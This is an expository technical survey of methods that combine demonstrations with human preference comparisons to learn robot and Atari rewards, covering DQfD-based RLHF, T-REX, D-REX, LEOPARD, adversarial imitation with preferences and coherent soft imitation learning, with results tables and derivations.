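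The program rescales the reward model every 100,000 steps to give its outputs a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 0.05 over the labelled clips. Comparisons don't determine the reward's zero point, and the size of the outputs depends more on how predictable the answers were than on how valuable a good moment is. Ibarz and colleagues chose 0.05 by experiment because deep reinforcement learning is very sensitive to the scale of the reward. The scale also affects the balance between reward and imitation, since an imitation margin of 1 equals the total reward from twenty steps at one standard deviation above average.

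Setting the mean reward to zero was fairly safe in this setting because the agent never saw a game end and experienced play as one continuous episode. But for a robot that delivers a cup and then stops, adding a constant to the reward at every step would encourage it to take longer, and subtracting one would encourage it to finish early.

The full schedule has 6,800 labels, with 500 at the start and 6,300 spread over the 50 million steps of training. After $T$ steps the labelling rate is roughly proportional to

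$$\frac{5\times 10^6}{T + 5\times 10^6},$$

so it halves by step five million and ends at one eleventh of its initial value. About 29% of the later labels fall in the first tenth of training. Three reduced schedules had a half, a quarter and a sixth as many labels, or 3,400, 1,700 and 1,133. Even the full schedule covers at most 340,000 steps of play, less than 1% of what the agent experienced.

### Results on nine games

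In most experiments the annotator was a program that preferred the clip with the higher game score. With these synthetic labels, demonstrations plus comparisons beat pure imitation in every game except Private Eye, and in six of the nine games even on the shortest schedule. The abstract reports seven wins, which the discussion connects with about 1,000 comparisons. The table gives average scores on the full schedule. The runs with demonstrations plus comparisons included the automatic labels, and the last column shows DQfD trained on the game's own score.

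| Game | Demonstrator | Comparisons alone | Demonstrations plus comparisons | DQfD with the true score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beamrider | 16,204 | 3,000 | 4,100 | 5,170 |
| Breakout | 38 | 100 | 85 | 310 |
| Enduro | 641 | 1,600 | 1,200 | 1,930 |
| Hero | 71,023 | no gain from more labels | 35,000 | 106,000 |
| Montezuma's Revenge | 33,220 | no progress | 3,000 | 4,640 |
| Pong | −8 | 19 | 19 | 11 |
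| Private Eye | 72,415 | no progress | 52,000 | 42,500 |
| Q\*bert | 89,210 | 5,800 | 14,000 | 21,800 |
| Seaquest | 74,374 | 1,000 | 500 | 12,400 |

Montezuma's Revenge is the clearest example of the argument about coverage. The player must get past several hazards before scoring anything, and an agent that starts from random play rarely does. Comparing two clips in which nothing happens produces a tie, and a reward model can't learn much from ties. Private Eye has the same problem. In Q\*bert, where agents do make progress from comparisons alone, demonstrations with the shortest schedule of comparisons still beat the full schedule without demonstrations. A fifth of the recordings, typically one episode, improved performance significantly, and half of them did about as well as the full set.

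The trained agent still scored well below the demonstrator in six games. In Montezuma's Revenge, DQfD reached only 4,640 even with the true score (last column), so most of the shortfall from the demonstrator's 33,220 comes from the learning algorithm, not the comparisons. In Seaquest, the same algorithm did about 25 times better with the true score, which points to the comparisons instead. The agent steers a submarine in this game and never learned to surface. Because the game never appeared to end, the small penalty for running out of air counted for less than the extra time spent shooting. The comparisons also didn't convey how valuable it is to bring divers to the surface, because they record only which clip is better, whether the scores are 11 and 10 or 100 and 10.

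In Private Eye, training on a reward learned from comparisons made the imitated policy much worse, unless the program also generated labels from the demonstrations. Rewards are rare in this game, so most pairs of short clips are ties, and reinforcement learning probably made the agent play worse by optimizing a learned reward that contained little information. Imitation is also hard to beat in this game, even for an agent with access to the true score.

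In Enduro, a racing game, demonstrations did harm because the demonstrator was weak. The agent beat the demonstrator in every condition, but the permanent imitation loss kept pulling it back towards the demonstrator's slower driving, and extra labels raised its score only when it had no demonstrations. Ibarz and colleagues tried phasing out the imitation loss during training. Enduro scores went up, but Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye scores fell as the loss faded. The imitation loss thus holds a policy back when the demonstration is poor, but it also keeps a policy on a path it could not have found alone. An engineer with a new robot task won't always know in advance which effect will be larger.

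Ibarz and colleagues estimate that demonstrations typically halved the human time needed to reach a given level of performance. At their rate of 750 labels an hour, the full schedule takes about nine hours, so halving it saves far more time than the demonstrations took in most games. They also scored each game on a scale from random play to the best result in any condition. The lowest score with demonstrations, automatic labels and 3,400 comparisons was higher than the median score with 6,800 comparisons and no demonstrations. Demonstrations helped a great deal in four games but made no significant difference in most of the others.

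### Human and synthetic annotators

Ibarz and colleagues repeated the experiments with contractors who had no background in reinforcement learning, using the full and half schedules. The contractors were told to judge only the outcome visible in the clips. Human labels did better than synthetic ones in Beamrider, about as well in most games, and clearly worse in Breakout, Montezuma's Revenge and Pong. Each human condition had one training run, while each synthetic condition had three. People labelled in batches about every six hours, or every 12 rounds, while the program that produced the synthetic labels did so after each round. The human-trained reward model therefore lagged further behind the policy, which may explain part of the difference.

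Random mistakes explain some of the rest. The contractors mislabelled between 5% and 10% of pairs. When Ibarz and colleagues added errors at this rate to the synthetic labels, performance dropped in Montezuma's Revenge but hardly changed in most games. The contractors also judged play differently from the game's score. In Montezuma's Revenge they marked down clips in which the character died, which the score doesn't penalise, and the agent became passive. In Pong and Breakout they cared more about hitting the ball than about scoring, so the agent sometimes benefited from losing the ball and getting an easy hit on the restart.

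The contractors' attempts to encourage exploration did more harm. They preferred clips in which the agent seemed to be exploring in a promising direction, and the agent learned to repeat the same fruitless movements. Ibarz and colleagues call this problem "reward pits". It probably arose because the learned reward, unlike proper reward shaping, didn't subtract reward when the agent went back. If a reward model gives reward whenever a character heads for a door, the agent can keep collecting it by approaching repeatedly without ever going through. In the coffee task, a teacher who always favoured clips of the arm moving away from the person could end up with an arm that sways back and forth. Demonstrations guided exploration more consistently because they showed the whole route.

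Short clips weren't always the problem. In Q\*bert, human labels didn't capture fine distinctions, such as whether the character had covered one tile or two, but over 1,000 steps the rewards learned from human and synthetic labels both tracked the score well.

### From Atari to robots

Very little of the evidence for this sequence comes from physical robots. A robot arm running at 15 steps a second would need about 39 days of continuous movement to complete the 50 million steps in the Atari experiments. *HELP* (2026), a paper on training robots after imitation, points out that every physical trial also wears the hardware and needs human supervision. DQfD can also fail when the demonstrations look slightly different from the agent's own play. Ibarz and colleagues accidentally blanked out the on-screen score slightly differently in the two, and this alone reduced the agent's scores to zero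 in the games that depended most on demonstrations. On a robot, a camera that moved a little after the demonstrations were recorded might have a similar effect.

The largest test of the sequence in a robot-like setting took place in a simulated house. Abramson, Ahuja and colleagues (2022), in *Improving Multimodal Interactive Agents with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, cloned an agent from recordings of people giving each other instructions, such as putting a tissue roll in the bathtub. They did not ask annotators to compare two runs, because free-form interactions differ too much to compare. Annotators instead watched single runs and marked the moments when the agent got closer to its goal or further from it. Each mark counts as a Bradley-Terry comparison between an earlier and a later moment of the same run. A network learns a utility $U$ from these comparisons, and the reward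 is the change in it,

$$r_t = U(x_{t+1}) - U(x_t).$$

As with reward shaping, the intermediate terms cancel over a run, so the agent gains nothing from going back and forth unless it ends up somewhere better. This removes one cause of reward pits if $U$ is accurate.

As in the Atari experiments, the agent kept a cloning loss throughout reinforcement learning. It succeeded in 89% of live interactions with people, 93% of the human rate and significantly better than cloning alone. When the task was to place one object next to another, further cloning no longer helped, but adding reinforcement learning roughly doubled the success rate. The annotators supplied 5.1 million marks on 364,690 five-minute episodes, about 30,000 hours of recorded play, which makes the method impractical for teaching a single household robot.

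Abramson and colleagues also tested repeated rounds of data collection and training on a single task, building a tower. They collected and annotated 55,000 episodes with the cloned agent, trained an improved agent, then collected 66,000 more episodes with that agent and trained a second. Each round produced a better agent, and the second agent scored higher than people did on the test. In both rounds, the policy started from the cloned agent's weights. The reward model did too, although copying weights from the policy to the reward model had destabilised training in Atari.

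For manipulation, Chen, Jha and colleagues (2025), in *FDPP*, started from a cloned diffusion policy, which produces a sequence of movements by gradually removing noise from random numbers. The comparisons served to add a preference that the demonstrations lacked. In one simulated task, a robot pushes a T-shaped block to a target and should now keep its tool out of a corner of the table. A person compared 1,024 pairs of single states, and reinforcement learning then maximised

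$$\mathbb{E}\big[r(S,A)\big] - \alpha\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big[p_\theta(A \mid S)\,\|\,p_{\mathrm{pre}}(A \mid S)\big].$$

The second term, a Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how far the action probabilities of the new policy $p_\theta$ have moved from those of the imitated policy $p_{\mathrm{pre}}$, and $\alpha$ sets how strongly this change is penalized. Unlike DQfD's imitation loss, which applies only to demonstrated states, this penalty applies to every state the robot visits.

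The share of runs that avoided the corner rose from 0 to 100%, although the paper labels this figure as the share that entered it, which contradicts its conclusion. Success at pushing the block fell from 98% to 90%, and the average run grew from 58 steps to 120 because the tool took a detour. On a block-stacking task, a preference for well-centred blocks cut the final offset from 3.9 to 0.9 centimetres and raised success from 88% to 92%. The learned reward covered only the new preference, so the robot's knowledge of the original task came only from the imitated policy. When $\alpha$ was too low, the robot began to forget how to push the block. Chen and colleagues collected one batch of comparisons, all on runs of the imitated policy, and did not test on a real robot.

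A loosely related method for social navigation has been tested on hardware. In *Feedback-efficient Active Preference Learning for Socially Aware Robot Navigation*, Wang, Wang and Min (2022) taught a simulated robot to move through a crowd. They recorded 500 keyboard demonstrations themselves, and ten raters gave 1,500 comparisons of segments about 15 seconds long. The starting policy came from training the robot to visit as many different states as possible, rather than from imitating the demonstrations. The demonstrations were added to the runs that raters compared, where raters could mark down the bad ones. With 15 simulated pedestrians, the robot was uncomfortably close to someone 4.8% of the time, against 6.1% for a version without the demonstrations and the exploration stage, and 25.1% for the best earlier method on this measure. Because Wang and colleagues removed both parts together,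 the experiment can't show what the demonstrations contributed.

They then ran the finished policies on a wheeled robot in 18 tests among ten volunteers. Volunteers who had come close to the robot rated the full method best for comfort and naturalness. They did not retrain the policies on the physical robot, so the test shows that behaviour learned in simulation carried over to a real room, though only a small group judged it.

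Comparisons are also harder to set up on physical robots. *Human-assisted Robotic Policy Refinement via Action Preference Optimization* (2025) dismisses an earlier method as infeasible in the real world because it needs pairs of runs under the same conditions. Its own method learns from moments when a person takes over control. The Bradley-Terry model doesn't require identical starts, but if one run began with the cup in an easier place, the person's choice partly reflects luck. Myers, Bıyık and Sadigh (2023), in *Active Reward Learning from Online Preferences*, object to training in rounds, since a robot already at work can't keep stopping to retrain. Their method has no imitation stage, and the robot instead prepares for a range of possible tasks in advance and asks a person to choose between two next actions while it is running.

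Torne, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *Freeform Preference Learning for Robotic Manipulation*, keep the rounds and change the rest of the procedure to suit a real Franka arm. Their loop begins with stored runs and an initial policy. People compare pairs of complete runs on several qualities that they name themselves, such as speed or carefulness, so a faster but rougher run can win on one and lose on the other. One reward model learns to score a run on any named quality. The policy then trains on the stored runs by supervised learning, with each run's scores as an extra input:

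$$-\sum_t \log \pi_\theta\big(a_t \mid s_t,\, l_1, r(\tau \mid l_1), \ldots, l_K, r(\tau \mid l_K)\big),$$

where $\tau$ is the run and $l_1$ to $l_K$ are the qualities. To get good behaviour, the user asks the trained policy for high scores. The new policy's runs join the store, and the next round begins. Torne and colleagues avoid the reinforcement learning algorithm used in many simulated studies because it needs too many trials on a real robot. In their version, the policy update is itself a form of imitation, with the comparisons telling the policy which runs were good and in what respect.

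They tested four tasks on the physical arm, including folding shorts and setting a table, and two in simulation. Across all six, their method beat training on success alone and training on a single overall preference by 38 percentage points. This is the best evidence here that comparisons can improve a policy on real hardware. However, the baselines use different feedback but start from the same policy, so how much starting with imitation helps remains unmeasured on a physical robot.

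*CLIFT* (2026), which adapts a large pretrained policy to a humanoid robot, needed far fewer answers. People compared 100 pairs of runs. Some runs were remote-controlled, including failures, and others came from the policy after its first round of imitation. A vision-language model proposed step-by-step scores, and the comparisons calibrated a single reward model for all the tasks. The failed runs provided examples of poor behaviour, which successful demonstrations alone would have lacked.

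## Turning demonstrations into comparisons and fitting both together

Demonstrations can also train the reward model directly. A program pairs them with the robot's own runs and labels the demonstration in each pair as preferred, without asking a person. One reward model trains on these pairs and the human answers together, with a single loss. The demonstration pairs stay in the training data to the end, so the seed reward is no longer a separate stage that later training may overwrite.

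### Automatic labels in Atari

Ibarz and colleagues tried a simple version of this. The annotator had compared 1,000 clips from the imitated policy's first runs. Their program paired each of these clips with a random clip from the demonstrations and labelled the demonstration as better. This added 1,000 labels without any human work.

The extra labels raised scores in Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, the three games chosen because they are hard to explore. In the last two, most pairs of the agent's own clips are ties, but an automatic label always marks one clip as better. The demonstration clips also come from the expert's whole route, so the labels probably led to high rewards in places that the imitated policy rarely reached, which would encourage the agent to go there.

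In Breakout, the labels lowered the score. Strong players cut a channel through the wall of bricks so that the ball bounces around behind it and clears many bricks at once, but the demonstrator never did this. Most of the labels may have been correct, since they compared the demonstrator only with early runs of the imitated policy. But a reward model that learns to favour whatever resembles the demonstrations would not learn from them to favour a ball behind the wall. How much the labels lowered the score is uncertain, because scores varied widely depending on whether the agent discovered the channel, and each condition had only three training runs.

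### Learning from ranked demonstrations

The automatic labels treat all demonstrations as equally good. Brown, Goo and colleagues (2019) instead order demonstrations from worst to best in *Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations*. Their method, trajectory-ranked reward extrapolation (T-REX), uses the Bradley-Terry loss to train a neural network to give the better demonstrations higher returns.

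Ordinary inverse reinforcement learning finds a reward that makes the demonstrations nearly optimal, so the robot ends up about as good as the demonstrator. T-REX instead fits a reward to the ranking of the demonstrations, and that reward may also apply to behaviour better than any of them. If the coffee arm's runs are ranked higher when the cup is more level, a reward for levelness fits the ranking and is highest for a perfectly level cup, even if no demonstrator managed one. A ranking also rules out useless rewards such as zero everywhere, which makes any demonstration optimal but can't rank one above another.

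The network trains on pairs of short clips, typically 50 to 100 observations long in Atari. The clip from the better demonstration starts at the same point as the other clip or later, so the network tends to learn rewards that grow as the game progresses. With 12 demonstrations from partly trained agents, ranked by their true scores, T-REX beat the best demonstration in seven of eight Atari games. It scored nothing in Hero, and in Pong it learned a reward that favoured long games without a clear winner. With one set of demonstrations for a simulated four-legged robot, the robot trained by T-REX travelled 7 units, while the best demonstration travelled 55.

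T-REX scored higher than the combined method of Ibarz and colleagues in Breakout, Q\*bert and Seaquest, although its best demonstrations were on average 38 times worse. It needed at most 66 comparisons, while the scores it was measured against took 6,800 (the T-REX paper gives 3,400, but Ibarz and colleagues report those scores for their full schedule). The two methods used different reinforcement learning algorithms, so the reward may not explain the whole difference.

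The ranking can contain some errors. On a simulated hopping robot, T-REX still worked when up to about 15% of pairs were ranked wrongly. When paid online workers ranked the Atari demonstrations, their majority answers agreed with the true scores on 59% to 88% of pairs across the games. T-REX still beat the best demonstration in five of eight games, but it scored almost nothing in Enduro, where agreement was lowest.

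### Ranking by added noise

D-REX (disturbance-based reward extrapolation) produces the ranking without a person. In *Better-than-Demonstrator Imitation Learning via Automatically-Ranked Demonstrations*, Brown, Goo and Niekum (2019) start from unranked demonstrations and deliberately make the imitated policy worse.

1. Behavioural cloning on ten demonstrations produces an imitated policy.
2. The program sets a noise level $\varepsilon$. At each step the policy takes a random action with probability $\varepsilon$ and its own choice otherwise.
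3. The program records 20 runs at each of five noise levels: 1, 0.75, 0.5, 0.25 and 0.02.
4. It ranks every run above every run with more noise, and leaves runs at the same level unranked. The 100 runs give 4,000 ranked pairs.
5. A neural network learns a reward from these pairs, as in T-REX.
6. Reinforcement learning trains a new policy on that reward.

Adding noise shows which features go with good behaviour. Suppose the cup tilts by 40 degrees on average when the coffee arm moves at random, by 25 degrees at half noise, and by 10 degrees without noise. A reward that drops by one point per degree fits this ranking and is highest at zero tilt. Reinforcement learning can therefore reduce the tilt below the 10 degrees that the imitated policy achieved. A feature that stays the same at every noise level, such as the colour of the desk, doesn't help explain the ranking and should get little weight.

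Brown and colleagues prove a condition under which the new policy is certain to beat the demonstrator. For a linear reward whose weights have absolute values summing to at most one, it is

$$J(\pi^*) - J(\mathcal{D}) > \epsilon_\Phi + \frac{2\|\epsilon\|_\infty}{1-\gamma}.$$

The left side is the gap in true return between the best possible policy and the demonstrations. On the right, $\epsilon_\Phi$ is the largest difference between the new policy's feature totals and those of the best policy, and $\|\epsilon\|_\infty$ is the largest error of the learned reward in any state. With a discount factor $\gamma$ of 0.99, an error of 0.01 per state adds 2 to the right side. Worse demonstrations make the left side larger, so the condition can hold with larger errors. Nobody can check the condition without knowing the true reward.

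D-REX beat the best demonstration in eight of nine simulated tasks. A two-legged running robot called HalfCheetah scored 973, against 188 for its single demonstration, and the Beam Rider agent scored 7,220, against 2,216 for the best demonstration. In Q\*bert, the agent scored over 22,000 by exploiting a known loophole in the game. The exception was Pong, where D-REX averaged −9.5 and the demonstrator averaged 3.7. To check whether the learned reward was just a bonus for staying alive, Brown and colleagues compared D-REX with a constant reward per step, which it beat in every Atari game except Pong. The reported scores somewhat overstate typical performance, since each is the best of three training runs as judged by the true score. The demonstrations also came from partly trained agents rather than people.

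All of this depends on noise making behaviour worse. A simplified analysis in the paper assumes that each state has one best action and that the imitated policy picks it with a fixed probability $p$. With many possible actions, a run of $T$ steps then contains about

$$T\big(1 - p(1-\varepsilon)\big)$$

mistakes. If $p = 0.6$ and $T = 100$, the number rises from 40 without noise to 70 at half noise and 100 with fully random actions. With a short list of actions, noise still adds mistakes as long as the policy picks the best one more often than chance would.

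But $p$ is not the same everywhere. If the demonstrator always passed too close to the seated person, the imitated policy will be wrong near that person almost every time, and a random movement there may be an improvement. If the noisy runs end up further from the person than the clean ones, D-REX learns a reward for getting close, which is worse than learning nothing about distance. In the Atari games and simulated robots tested, average performance fell fairly steadily as noise increased, but an individual feature could have improved at the same time.

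The ranking is also of little use if even slight noise makes performance drop sharply. Once the arm has spilled the coffee, more random movement makes little difference, yet D-REX still ranks the noisier run lower. *Learning from Suboptimal Demonstration via Self-Supervised Reward Regression* (2020) addresses this by estimating from the runs how performance changes with noise, instead of using only the order of the noise levels. It reports results on average 87.5% better than D-REX on three robotics tasks. A more basic problem for a physical arm is that producing the bad runs would mean making it move at random around a laptop and a person.

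D-REX doesn't ask people for comparisons, but its ranked pairs have the same form as human answers, so both can go into the same loss. Brown and colleagues' Bayesian REX keeps a probability distribution over rewards and accepts rankings from people, from added noise or from the order in which a learner improved. A constant sets how much to trust the labels.

### A discriminator that also learns from comparisons

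Adversarial imitation learning compares the demonstrations with the current policy throughout training. A network called a discriminator receives steps from both and estimates the probability $D(s,a)$ that a step came from a demonstration. One common choice of reward is

$$f(s,a) = \ln\frac{D(s,a)}{1-D(s,a)}.$$

If the discriminator gives a step a 90% probability of coming from a demonstration, the robot's reward for that step is about 2.2. Training the policy on this reward makes its behaviour more like the demonstrations. The discriminator then retrains on the new behaviour, and the cycle repeats. When the discriminator can no longer distinguish the robot's behaviour from the demonstrations, $D$ is one half and the reward is zero everywhere. Ibarz and colleagues describe their automatic labels as closely related to this method, but they created those labels only once, from the first runs.

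Taranovic and colleagues (2022) added human comparisons in *Adversarial Imitation Learning with Preferences*. In outline, the joint loss is

$$\text{loss} = \text{loss}_{\text{demonstrations}} + \lambda\,\text{loss}_{\text{comparisons}},$$

where the first part trains the network to recognise demonstrations, the second trains it to score preferred behaviour higher, and $\lambda$ sets the balance. In the coffee task, the demonstrations would quickly produce a high reward for moving towards the far side of the desk, and comparisons could add a reward for keeping away from the person. The full method also begins by training the policy to visit varied states, and it selects comparisons whose answers are uncertain.

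The comparison part of the loss uses evidence about which behaviour people want, while the discriminator part responds to anything that distinguishes the demonstrator from the robot. For example, if the demonstrator's hand appears in the recorded images, the discriminator can use it to identify demonstrations, even though the hand has nothing to do with the task.

### One loss for successes, failures and comparisons

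Brown, Ek and Mullins (2025), in *Learning from Preferences and Mixed Demonstrations in General Settings*, present LEOPARD, a method that turns all the feedback into rankings. (This is Jason Brown, not the Daniel Brown who worked on T-REX and D-REX.) LEOPARD ranks each successful demonstration above every run of the robot, and every run above each failed demonstration. If someone has also ranked the successes against each other, or the failures against each other, it includes those rankings. Each human comparison of two clips becomes a separate ranking.

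For each run or clip $\tau_i$ that ranks above something else, the method calculates the probability of choosing it from a set made up of itself and everything ranked below it:

$$P(\tau_i) = \frac{e^{\beta R(\tau_i)}}{e^{\beta R(\tau_i)} + \sum_{\tau_k < \tau_i} e^{\beta R(\tau_k)}}.$$

Here $R$ is the predicted return, and $\beta$ measures how reliable the source is. The loss is the sum of $-\ln P(\tau_i)$ over all the rankings, plus a penalty on abrupt changes in reward from one step to the next. With two clips, the formula is the Bradley-Terry model. If one demonstration is compared with 100 runs that each have a return of zero, the demonstration's probability reaches one half when its return is $\ln 100 \approx 4.6$ (for $\beta = 1$).

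Each successful demonstration must individually score higher than the robot's runs. If the demonstrations only had to score higher as a group, one excellent demonstration could make up for a weaker one that scored below the robot's current behaviour. In the coffee task, the robot might start by leaving the cup where it is, while one demonstration shows the cup being carried halfway and another shows it being delivered. If carrying the cup halfway scores below leaving it in place, the robot may never get far enough to discover that delivering it scores higher.

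LEOPARD starts with random runs instead of cloning the demonstrator. In each of eight rounds, it then collects comparisons, trains the reward model on all the feedback and trains the policy by reinforcement learning. Brown and colleagues tested it on four simulated tasks with 16 training runs each, using computer-generated comparisons. Successful demonstrations came from agents trained on the true reward, and failed ones from agents trained to score as badly as possible.

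They compared it with two other methods. One fits a reward to the demonstrations by inverse reinforcement learning, then trains it further on comparisons. The other uses the loss functions of Taranovic and colleagues without the special exploration stage or choice of comparisons. The table gives the final true reward with the feedback budget split evenly between successful demonstrations and comparisons, using the best setting for each baseline.

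| Task | LEOPARD | Demonstrations, then comparisons | Adversarial imitation with preferences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half Cheetah | 5,650 | 1,540 | 25 |
| Cliff Walking | 670 | 1 | −172 |
| Lunar Lander | −140 | −1,720 | −684 |
| Ant | 2,630 | −766 | 150 |

LEOPARD won by a wide margin, but the sequential baseline was weak. Inverse reinforcement learning alone, with the whole budget used for demonstrations, did better than the two-stage version on all four tasks, scoring 1,780 on Ant, for example, instead of −766. Switching to comparisons may have erased part of what the reward model had learned, though the two-stage version also had only half as many demonstrations. The baseline also lacked the cloned starting policy and permanent imitation loss that Ibarz and colleagues used, and it didn't keep a distribution over rewards as DemPref does. The experiment therefore supports training on both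 sources together over one common way of training on them in turn, but it doesn't show whether joint training is better than the other sequential methods.

The benefit of mixing feedback was less clear. Using half the budget for comparisons, instead of all of it for successful demonstrations, gave higher average scores on Half Cheetah and Cliff Walking but lower ones on Lunar Lander and Ant. LEOPARD got its best Cliff Walking score, 883, with successful and failed demonstrations together, but that combination scored only 2,870 on Half Cheetah, against 5,020 with successes alone. The robot's own runs in Cliff Walking can be as bad as the failed demonstrations, so Brown and colleagues dropped the rule that ranks those runs above the failures for that task. They also removed outliers from the Cliff Walking results, including two of LEOPARD's 16 runs in the table.

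### How much each source should count

When demonstrations and comparisons share a loss, someone has to decide how much each counts. In the Atari experiments, automatic labels fell from two thirds of the data at the start to about 13% at the end of the full schedule as human answers came in. LEOPARD gives each source a weight that grows with the amount of data in it, so 1,000 comparisons count for more than one demonstration. D-REX can produce 4,000 ranked pairs from ten demonstrations. If every pair had equal weight, these would outweigh 100 answers from a teacher, even though they all come from a single assumption about noise.

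The weights matter most when the sources disagree. Suppose the demonstrations pass close to the seated person, and the robot's newer runs keep further away. There are $m$ automatic labels that favour the close runs and $n$ human answers that favour the distant ones. If distance is the only difference between the runs, the Bradley-Terry loss is lowest when

$$R(\text{far}) - R(\text{close}) = \ln\frac{n}{m}.$$

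With 30 automatic labels and 10 answers, the reward model predicts only a 25% chance that the teacher prefers the distant run, even though the teacher chose it in all 10 answers. It would take more than 30 such answers to raise the prediction above 50%. If each automatic label counts for a tenth as much, the same 10 answers raise the prediction to 77%.

Real runs differ in more than one way, and a joint fit can use this. If the demonstrations also keep the cup more level, the reward model can attribute their high rank to the level cup and use the answers to learn how distance affects the reward. But the loss doesn't guarantee this result. LEOPARD comes with a proof that every ranked pair is in the right order if the total loss is below $\ln 2$, or about 0.69. Two contradictory labels on the same pair add at least 1.39 to the loss, so the guarantee doesn't apply when the sources conflict.

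When demonstrations and comparisons conflict, a neural network trained on demonstrations first and comparisons afterwards tends to fit the comparisons, because the demonstrations no longer affect the loss. This helps if the teacher is correcting an oversight, but the network may also forget things that only the demonstrations conveyed. DemPref also collects demonstrations before comparisons, but its belief about the reward is always based on both.

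Another problem arises when the robot becomes better than its demonstrator, as happened in Enduro. Labels that automatically rank the demonstrator above the robot are then usually wrong. Ibarz and colleagues limited this risk by comparing demonstrations only with the first runs of the imitated policy. LEOPARD ranks successful demonstrations above all the robot's runs, including future ones, so it adds more false labels whenever the robot outperforms the demonstrator. A discriminator has a similar fault, since it treats better-than-human behaviour as a sign that a step didn't come from a demonstration. LEOPARD's experiments hardly tested this problem because the demonstrations came from the best of several agents trained on the true reward, which is much harder to outperform than a person steering a robot arm from a keyboard.

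T-REX and D-REX avoid the problem by never ranking the new policy, but then nothing corrects the reward when the policy does something new. A teacher could instead compare a demonstration with a current run, much as people do in DemPref's Iterated Correction. LEOPARD's loss can already treat the teacher's answer as an ordinary comparison, and once the teacher starts preferring the robot's runs, the program could stop automatically labelling the demonstrations as better.

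## Deriving the reward from the imitated policy's own probabilities

Automatic labels and discriminators both depend on comparing the robot's own behaviour with the demonstrations, which a cloned policy may make unnecessary. The policy assigns a probability to every action in every state. In *Coherent Soft Imitation Learning*, Watson, Huang and Heess (2023) show that these probabilities already define a reward, so cloning yields both the policy and the seed reward. They call this reward coherent because the imitated policy is optimal for it from the start.

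### Running reinforcement learning backwards

Reinforcement learning normally takes a reward and produces a policy. The derivation goes the other way, and it starts from a variant called entropy-regularised reinforcement learning. The robot pays a cost for departing from a prior policy $p(a \mid s)$ that the engineer fixes in advance, usually one that treats all actions as equally likely. It maximises

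$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t \Big(r(s_t,a_t) - \alpha \log \frac{\pi(a_t \mid s_t)}{p(a_t \mid s_t)}\Big)\Big].$$

The constant $\alpha$, the temperature, sets the price of departing from the prior. The best policy for this objective has a simple form:

$$\pi(a \mid s) = p(a \mid s)\, \exp\!\Big(\frac{Q(s,a) - V(s)}{\alpha}\Big).$$

Here $Q(s,a)$ is the value of taking action $a$ in state $s$ and acting well afterwards. $V(s)$ is the value of the state, set so that the probabilities sum to one. If swinging wide of the seated person has a value of 2 and brushing past has a value of 1, with $\alpha = 1$ and an even prior, the policy swings wide 73% of the time. The Bradley-Terry model gave the same figure for a teacher choosing between returns of 2 and 1, because the two formulas have the same form.

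Taking logarithms gives $\alpha \log(\pi/p) = Q - V$. The value of an action is its immediate reward plus the discounted value of the next state, $Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}[V(s')]$. Substituting this gives the coherent reward,

$$\tilde r(s,a) = \alpha \log \frac{\pi(a \mid s)}{p(a \mid s)} = r(s,a) + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}[V(s')] - V(s).$$

The right-hand side is the true reward plus a shaping term, with $V$ in place of $h$, so $\tilde r$ and $r$ have the same best policy. In the two-action example, the log ratios are 0.38 and −0.62, which differ by exactly 1, as the true values do. The ratios can be calculated without knowing $r$ or $V$, using only the demonstrator's action probabilities, which behavioural cloning estimates.

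The argument assumes that the probability of a demonstrator choosing an action rises exponentially with the action's long-term value. DemPref makes much the same assumption about whole runs, but it leaves out the divisor that turns the exponential into a probability. Cloning avoids this problem because a cloned policy's probabilities sum to one by construction.

Cloning can't remove the shaping term. The values $V$ are specific to the setting in which the person gave the demonstrations, so the reward may not carry over to a desk with a different layout. Watson and colleagues accept this limitation because separating the true reward from the shaping term would require demonstrations from two different environments or discount factors, which someone teaching a single robot rarely has.

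### The reward in numbers

Suppose $\alpha$ is 1 and the coffee arm chooses a sideways speed between −1 and 1. A uniform prior has a density of 0.5 over this range. In a familiar state, the cloned policy is a bell curve centred on the demonstrated speed, with a standard deviation of 0.1.

| Action | Density under the cloned policy | Coherent reward |
|---|---|---|
| The cloned action | 3.99 | 2.1 |
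| One width away | 2.42 | 1.6 |
| Two widths away | 0.54 | 0.1 |
| Three widths away | 0.04 | −2.4 |
| Any action, where the policy has reverted to the prior | 0.50 | 0 |

An arm with seven joints has seven such terms, so its maximum reward would be about 14.5 per step. Watson and colleagues set $\alpha$ to one divided by the number of action dimensions, which brings the maximum back to 2.1.

The penalties depend on how consistent the demonstrator was, not on how much each behavior matters. If the speeds had varied half as much, the width would be 0.05, and the action that now gets −2.4 would get about −15. Departing from a habit the demonstrator never thought about can therefore be penalized more than departing from a precaution they took in varying ways.

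As the last row of the table shows, an arm that drifts off the demonstrated path gets zero reward whatever it does there, and can get a positive reward again only by returning. Reinforcement learning on this reward therefore teaches the arm to recover, which behavioural cloning does not. The demonstrations contain no recoveries, so the robot learns from its own experience which actions bring it back.

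Watson and colleagues tested this in a small artificial world with one start, one goal and one forbidden state. Without wind, the cloned policy matched the expert's score of 1.237. They then added a random wind that none of the policies had trained with. The expert's score fell to 0.052 and the clone's to 0.002, but the policy trained on the coherent reward scored 0.044. A policy trained on a reward from an ordinary classifier also scored 0.044, but the coherent reward achieves this with a simpler procedure.

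### Getting back to zero

A standard neural network doesn't guarantee a reward of zero in unfamiliar states, because it trains only on the demonstrated states and nothing constrains its output elsewhere. Watson and colleagues found that the usual Gaussian policy networks tend to collapse onto the limits of the action range when they extrapolate. The cloned policy would then be very confident in states that no demonstrator visited, which reinforcement learning is good at finding, and the formula would turn this confidence into a large reward for pushing a joint to its limit.

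Their remedy is a network called HetStat, which compresses the state to a short list of numbers, preferably fewer than 20, and feeds the list through a wide last layer of periodic functions such as sine waves. The weights on these waves have a probability distribution instead of fixed values. Near the demonstrations, the data constrain the weighted sum tightly, and the policy is narrow. Far from them, the waves fall out of step, the uncertainty returns to its original level, and the action probabilities return roughly to the prior. Statisticians call such a model a stationary process because its behaviour depends on distance from the data, not on location.

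The reversion is only approximate, so Watson and colleagues also refine the reward during training. They raise it on the demonstrations and lower it on the robot's own actions, much as a discriminator would, and this helps most when demonstrations are few. The compression may also be a weak point. If the short list omits the seated person, a state with the person in a new chair will look familiar, and the reward there will not fall to zero as it should.

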